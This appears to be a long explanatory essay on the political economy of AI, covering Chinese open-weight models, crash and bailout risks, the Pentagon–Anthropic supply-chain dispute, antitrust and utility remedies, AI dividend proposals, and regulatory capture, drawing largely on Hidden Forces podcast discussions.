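Zhipu's model is open-weight, meaning that people can download its trained parameters and run it without asking the maker. American companies have started to build on such models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, have used Chinese ones for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated the three companies with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. It also found that their use is hard to track, so nobody knows how much business the American labs are losing.

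The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat is smaller than it looks, because the frontier labs' own models are getting cheaper too. Epoch's science example supports him, since OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one. But a lab that keeps its customers by cutting prices earns less from each of them. A price cut also doesn't give customers the control they get from downloading a model, which nobody can then withdraw. A lab can retire or restrict its own models whenever it likes.

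Doctorow expects some of the value in AI to pass to open models after the bubble, but somebody has to pay to develop new ones. By the committee's account, the leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and survive on state investment and subsidized compute, so Doctorow's complaint about the American labs applies to them too. Some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The committee also says the developers copied abilities from American models by collecting their answers on a large scale. Its chairmen want Washington to act against Chinese AI, so they have reason to stress the copying. If they are right, the Chinese developers depend partly on the American labs they are undercutting.

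Open models also need computers, so a firm that runs one on rented servers still pays the hyperscaler.

Cheap AI can still spread benefits widely. What Hidden Forces calls Pradhan's contrarian view of AI and inequality comes partly from using AI tools in his own research. He believes AI differs in kind from earlier technological revolutions because its effects are spread so thinly across white-collar work. His view is compatible with Will Manidis's point that AI wealth is gathering in a few hands, because Pradhan is talking about who gains from using AI and Manidis about who gets rich from owning it. Spreadsheets, for example, made millions of office workers more productive and also helped make Microsoft one of the largest companies in the world.

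### After a crash

Doctorow thinks the end of the AI bubble will do more damage than the 2008 financial crisis and rival the fall in share prices at the start of the Covid pandemic. American shares fell by about a third in early 2020 but recovered within months, while the 2008 crisis did lasting harm because it spread through the banks. A fall in AI shares would also need to spread through lenders to do such lasting harm. Kedrosky fears something similar, that the United States may be heading for a balance sheet recession like Japan's, in which people and companies spend years paying off debt instead of buying things.

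Doctorow also expects cheap hardware and skilled workers to be valuable after a crash. The dotcom crash is an encouraging precedent because telecom companies left behind fibre-optic cable that others used for decades. But AI chips, which Kedrosky compares to bananas, would wear out within years, however cheaply a bankrupt data centre sold them. The buildings and power connections would last. The most likely buyers would be companies with cash, including several hyperscalers. Amazon lost more than 90% of its market value in the dotcom crash and went on to dominate online shopping.

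Many Americans would lose money in a crash without having chosen to invest in AI. An index fund buys shares in proportion to what each company is worth, so when a few companies' shares soar, those companies make up more of the fund. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher has $100,000 in such a fund and AI companies make up 35% of it. If their shares halve and the rest of the fund holds its value, the teacher loses $17,500. Retirement plans keep buying the same mix every month. Kedrosky and Kofinas discussed how investors can diversify when even broad index funds are a concentrated bet on AI.

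Savers who own shares in these companies don't necessarily have a say in how they are run. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose most of the board. Public shareholders will carry much of the financial risk but can't outvote the founders' company or the trust.

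A government has several reasons to rescue the market in this situation. According to Hidden Forces, the analyst Jim Bianco argued on the show in October 2026 that share gains now matter more than wages to American consumer spending. If so, a crash would hurt shops as well as pensions. AI investment also supports economic growth directly. Kedrosky told Krugman that it accounted for more than half of American growth in the first half of 2025. In November 2026 Kofinas and Chase Taylor discussed how the stock market has become a kind of public utility, which the government feels it must protect even if doing so harms the country's long-term economic health.

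Doctorow believes today's valuations will need such help. He expects open bailouts and quieter favours from regulators. His example of a quieter favour is the recent stock market listing of SpaceX, which owns a huge AI data centre. Washington may have less to offer than it did in 2008, since both Kedrosky and Pradhan think governments are running short of room to borrow. People with no shares would help pay for a rescue without having gained from the boom.

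A rescue could also leave the industry more concentrated. JPMorgan Chase grew during the 2008 financial crisis, when American officials helped it buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns and months later sold it Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail.

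## Who can check the AI companies, and by what means?

A government that can rescue AI companies should be able to restrain them, but Kofinas's guests disagree about how much power the American government still has. One thinks it is losing power to both individuals and companies, while another thinks it already rules together with the platforms.

### A government losing power

Miles Taylor was chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security in Donald Trump's first term, later ran security strategy at Google, and now advises AI and defence companies. On Kofinas's show in May 2026, he argued that AI weakens central government by giving individuals abilities that only governments used to have. In the second hour, he and Kofinas discussed the concentration of private power among a few "AI titans and tech oligarchs", according to Hidden Forces' *AI and the Collapse of State Power*.

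Taylor's example of the first trend is Russian interference in the 2016 American election, which he says took about 500 people. According to a machine transcript of the free hour of Hidden Forces' *AI and the Collapse of State Power* (2026), he says he could now run a similar operation alone on perhaps a thousandth of the budget. He sees the same change in cyberattacks and drones. Engineered diseases worry him most, because nobody can switch off a pathogen. He argues that people form governments first of all for protection, so a government that can't protect them will lose their trust. The election example shows that propaganda has become much cheaper to produce, but persuading people with it may be as hard as ever.

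AI can give power to everyone and to a few companies at once if people rent their new abilities from those companies. Kofinas told Taylor that Claude, Anthropic's model, is a better senior producer than anyone he has tried to hire. He can do more with a small staff, but Anthropic can raise the price or withdraw the model. Attackers become more capable too, so the government needs the companies' help to stop them. It can't easily hire its own experts, because by Taylor's estimate an AI engineer earns close to $500,000 before stock options and a fairly senior civil servant about $150,000.

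Open-weight models advance only one of the two trends, because they give an attacker new abilities without giving any lab power over the attacker. Taylor thinks the companies control even their own models poorly, and cites a leak of Claude's source code. The leak is weak evidence, because nobody can run a model from source code without its trained parameters.

Kofinas found much of this persuasive. As far as he knew, earlier technological revolutions had only increased the government's powers, because the public demanded that it regulate industry or, after 11 September, keep them safe. "Whereas now it feels like the opposite might be true," he said. He wondered how a central bureaucracy could manage a technology that can improve itself.

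Kofinas was more cautious about what might replace central government. Taylor expects power to pass to states, towns and perhaps a "network state". In this idea, from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, people choose their political community much as they choose an online one. Kofinas said it had never made sense to him, because national governments have the legal monopoly on force and can always escalate. He would reconsider if they could no longer keep people safe. He also reminded Taylor that America's first confederation had no central authority to tax or enforce laws. Taylor's own plan for biological threats has a similar difficulty, since he wants local defences but also national spending on the scale that followed 11 September.

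Taylor is sure that no agreement between the United States and China will control AI for long. He compares AI to encryption. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI couldn't get into an attacker's iPhone, and Washington argued over whether to make companies give investigators a way into encrypted products. Congress never required it. Taylor says such a law wouldn't have worked anyway, because people would have bought encrypted products from abroad.

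But encryption runs on any phone, while training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings that are hard to hide. Governments can find those buildings and control the sale of chips. Taylor's comparison fits last year's AI abilities better than this year's, because people can download models with last year's abilities.

Kofinas covered the San Bernardino case in his 2017 monologue. He told Taylor that people had "the luxury of time" for such debates then and are now "at the mercy of events". In 2022, he had sounded more hopeful about activism.

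### Partners or rivals

Jacob Siegel, a writer and editor at Tablet magazine, thinks government has gained power by working through technology companies. He appeared on the show in March 2026 to discuss his book on what he calls the information state. Hidden Forces' *The Information State* describes this as a regime that governs by controlling "the codes and protocols of the digital public arena" rather than by force or democratic consent. In Siegel's history, the internet began in Pentagon research and came back under government direction after 11 September. Reason's *The Rise of the Information State* (2026) adds that he sees control exercised through platform moderation and partnerships between agencies and companies.

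Such a partnership can get around the limits on each partner. For example, an official who cannot legally ban a statement can ask a platform to remove it, and the platform may agree because it wants the official's goodwill. The person who made the statement then has no law to challenge in court, and voters may never learn of the request. If power works this way, giving officials more influence over AI companies could make both the officials and the companies more powerful.

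Siegel had made part of this case to Kofinas in April 2023. According to Hidden Forces, he argued that the campaign against disinformation confused domestic populism with foreign attack and made Americans targets of their own intelligence agencies. But he also considers the information state brittle, because the networks that extended elite control also helped people organise against it. Miles Taylor holds a similar view on this point.

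Taylor and Siegel would probably disagree about Taylor's work at Google. Taylor joined after the company had pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and he helped bring it back to working with security agencies. He wanted the government to anticipate new technology. Under Siegel's theory, the same work would be part of the problem.

Both men tend to describe the state as a single actor, but the investment researcher Chase Taylor does not. In November 2026, he and Kofinas discussed the contest between the national security state and the White House's Silicon Valley allies. According to Hidden Forces, they talked about the ousting and reinstatement of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and who, if anyone, had directed the company to undermine export controls. If officials did encourage Nvidia, one part of the government was helping the company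 evade another part's rules. A powerful company with allies inside the government can resist regulation without having to defeat the government as a whole.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a good test of these theories because the government tried to overrule a frontier lab. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) calls an extraordinary step.

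Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

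The dispute counts against a simple version of Miles Taylor's argument, because the government was able to punish one of the world's leading AI companies and defend the punishment in court. When Google left Project Maven, by contrast, officials had to win the company back. But a designation can only exclude a supplier, not force it to provide a model on the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic's revenue still multiplied in the first half of 2026.

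Siegel's theory only partly fits this case. A lab that sues the Pentagon is hardly its partner, but the Pentagon may have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to act like one. The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

It is also unclear who was checking whom. Anthropic was trying to limit government surveillance, which Kofinas had feared for years, but this meant a private company was telling an elected government what the government could do. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution (2026), the policy researcher Dean Ball and the economist Russ Roberts discussed whether a company can demand such limits where national security is at stake. According to Hidden Forces, Kofinas later interviewed Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

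Whoever is right about that, a contract is a poor way to protect citizens from surveillance, because the Pentagon can buy from another lab that sets fewer restrictions. A law against the surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

### Violence and votes

Will Manidis, the healthcare AI founder, expects the concentration of AI wealth to lead to violence because it excludes most people from gains like those they could share in earlier waves of technology. He predicts attacks on infrastructure and people before society settles on a new social contract, according to Hidden Forces' *God, AI, and the Coming Violence*. A week later, Miles Taylor also predicted unrest, with attacks on data centres and undersea cables.

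These are forecasts, and Manidis bases his on a parallel with the labour violence that came before the New Deal. That violence often failed to check companies. At Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892, steelworkers fought the company's private guards and won the day's battle, but the state then sent in its militia and the company broke the union. Strikes in 1934 did add to the pressure for the labour law that Congress passed the following year, but so did elections. Attacks on data centres might also give the government a reason to protect the companies more closely.

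Peaceful opposition has already had some effect. Saunders notes in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres in June 2026. At about the same time, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing the electricity that data centres use. People who have lost their jobs to software can still vote and object to building permits. However, a moratorium on new data centres doesn't affect the ones that companies already own.

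Alap Shah, a hedge fund manager, expects politics to absorb much of the anger. In Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*, he told Kofinas that both American parties will move left on redistribution but still disagree on culture.

### Antitrust, utility rules and data

Tim Wu thinks the remedies for platform power already exist. According to Hidden Forces, he and Kofinas discussed several in their February episode, though they focused more on platforms than on AI labs.

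Antitrust enforcement lets a court stop a company from abusing a monopoly or order it to sell part of its business. It suits an app store whose customers can't easily leave, but is less suited to frontier labs, because several of them compete fiercely and the law doesn't forbid a company from being large. Cases also take years, by which time the market may have changed.

A line-of-business restriction keeps the owner of an essential service out of the businesses that depend on it. After the telephone monopoly AT&T was broken up in the 1980s, the local telephone companies could not make telephone equipment. A similar rule could stop an app store's owner from promoting its own bill-checking app over the one made by the six-person firm described earlier. The rule is harder to apply to a lab, because a general chatbot can check medical bills without its maker launching a separate product. If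 the rule also kept hyperscalers from owning stakes in labs, the labs would have to raise billions of dollars elsewhere.

Utility rules require a company to serve everyone on fair terms, and price caps limit what it can charge. If a regulator cut the app store's commission from 30% to 10%, the store would take $2 instead of $6 on each $20 subscription, and the firm's profit would rise from $2 to $6. But the lab could then raise its own charge from $5 to $9 and take the whole gain, unless the firm could switch to a competitor. Capping the lab's prices too would be difficult because the price of a given ability falls so quickly that a cap that was strict in January might be far above the market price by December.

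Wu and Kofinas also discussed making platforms disclose their objective functions, which define what their software is built to maximise, such as the time people spend watching videos. Disclosure could reveal that an AI assistant favours businesses that pay its owner. But a language model's behaviour comes from its training, not from one published formula, so outsiders would need to test the model too. Customers who learn that an assistant is biased also need another one they can switch to.

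They also considered a publicly funded alternative to Meta and X. This is the only one of these remedies that addresses both of Kofinas's complaints about platforms, since a public platform might bring people together without giving a private company more power. But users would have to trust whoever ran it, and Siegel's readers probably wouldn't.

Siegel and Kofinas discussed antitrust, the prosecution of foreign disinformation campaigns, and private ownership of data. If people owned the records of their behaviour, companies would need permission to use them, which would answer Zuboff's complaint that companies simply take them. But most people would probably sign their rights away by clicking "agree", and one person's data is worth too little to bargain with. Owning behavioural records would also do little to check companies that train models on the public web. If ownership covered that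 text too, the richest labs could best afford to pay for it.

### Taxes and dividends

Shah wants to tax the gains from AI and share them. *The Compact Is the Cage*, a hostile reply by the blogger annode, gives the details of his plan, the American Prosperity Compact. Companies would pay a value-added tax and a "displacement tax" that rises as they replace workers with AI. A national fund would pay every American a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund pays Alaskans. Shah co-founded a company that makes an AI agent, but he says the plan would raise his own taxes.

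The displacement tax would miss companies that displace workers without laying anyone off. A bank that replaced 500 clerks with software would have to pay it, but a new company that took the bank's customers without ever hiring clerks would not, even though it displaced just as many people. Companies can also move profits abroad, and according to annode, Shah concedes that his plan needs stronger international coordination on tax.

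Some politicians want the public to own shares in AI companies instead. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make the largest AI companies give half their equity to a public fund, while OpenAI is reportedly considering giving 5% voluntarily. Polcz and Bearer-Friend, whose framework the bill adopted, prefer a compulsory transfer in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026). In June investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year, or about $60 if the fund held half of OpenAI. Stakes in other companies would add to these payments, which are far too small to replace a salary.

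A dividend also gives the public money without necessarily giving it power. Annode objects that a shareholder has a vote, while the recipient of a dividend depends on whoever controls the fund. Fortune reported that both the Sanders plan and the voluntary one left open who would sit on the fund's board and whether its shares would carry votes. Without votes, the public couldn't direct the companies paying it.

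With voting shares, the government would own a large part of the companies it is supposed to regulate, and would lose money whenever a regulation lowered their value. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, warned, much as Siegel did, that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun.

### Rules that protect the largest firms

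Regulation can also strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. In September 2026 Kofinas discussed AI risk with Harper Reed and John Borthwick. Hidden Forces' *Will AI Really Kill Us All?* (2026) includes among their topics the danger that "safety narratives become instruments of regulatory capture". Regulatory capture here means established firms using regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

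Suppose a law required every developer to pass safety tests that cost $5 million. That would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but half the yearly revenue of a startup that takes in $10 million. The large lab might welcome the law. It could sincerely believe in the danger and still benefit, which makes regulatory capture hard to prove from a company's motives.

Legislators can reply by aiming the rules at the largest firms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Robert Wiblin, interviewing Dean Ball, notes that Ball supported this bill after opposing an earlier California one. Sanders's bill sets its threshold at $200 million a year, according to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*.

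American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the $200 million threshold would probably cover more than the leading companies. A firm just below the threshold would also have a strong reason to stop growing, because one more sale could make it lose half its equity. SB 53's duties are much lighter, so a company loses less by crossing its threshold.

Reed and Borthwick have an interest in this argument. Reed runs a venture-backed AI company, and Borthwick's firm, Betaworks, invests in AI startups. Expensive rules would hurt startups most. That doesn't make Reed and Borthwick wrong, and the large labs have interests too. Borthwick also influences whom Kofinas interviews. He introduced Kofinas to Miles Taylor, and Kofinas joked on air about the "concentrated amount of power" Borthwick has over the show.

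Size thresholds restrain powerful companies but do little about Taylor's other fear, a lone attacker using a downloaded model. Rules strict enough to keep dangerous models from everyone would have to cover small developers too, and would probably favour the largest labs. Paul Kedrosky and Kofinas discussed why serious regulation is likely to come only after a major failure. Officials would then write rules in a hurry, and if Taylor is right about government pay, many of the experts they consulted would work for the companies.
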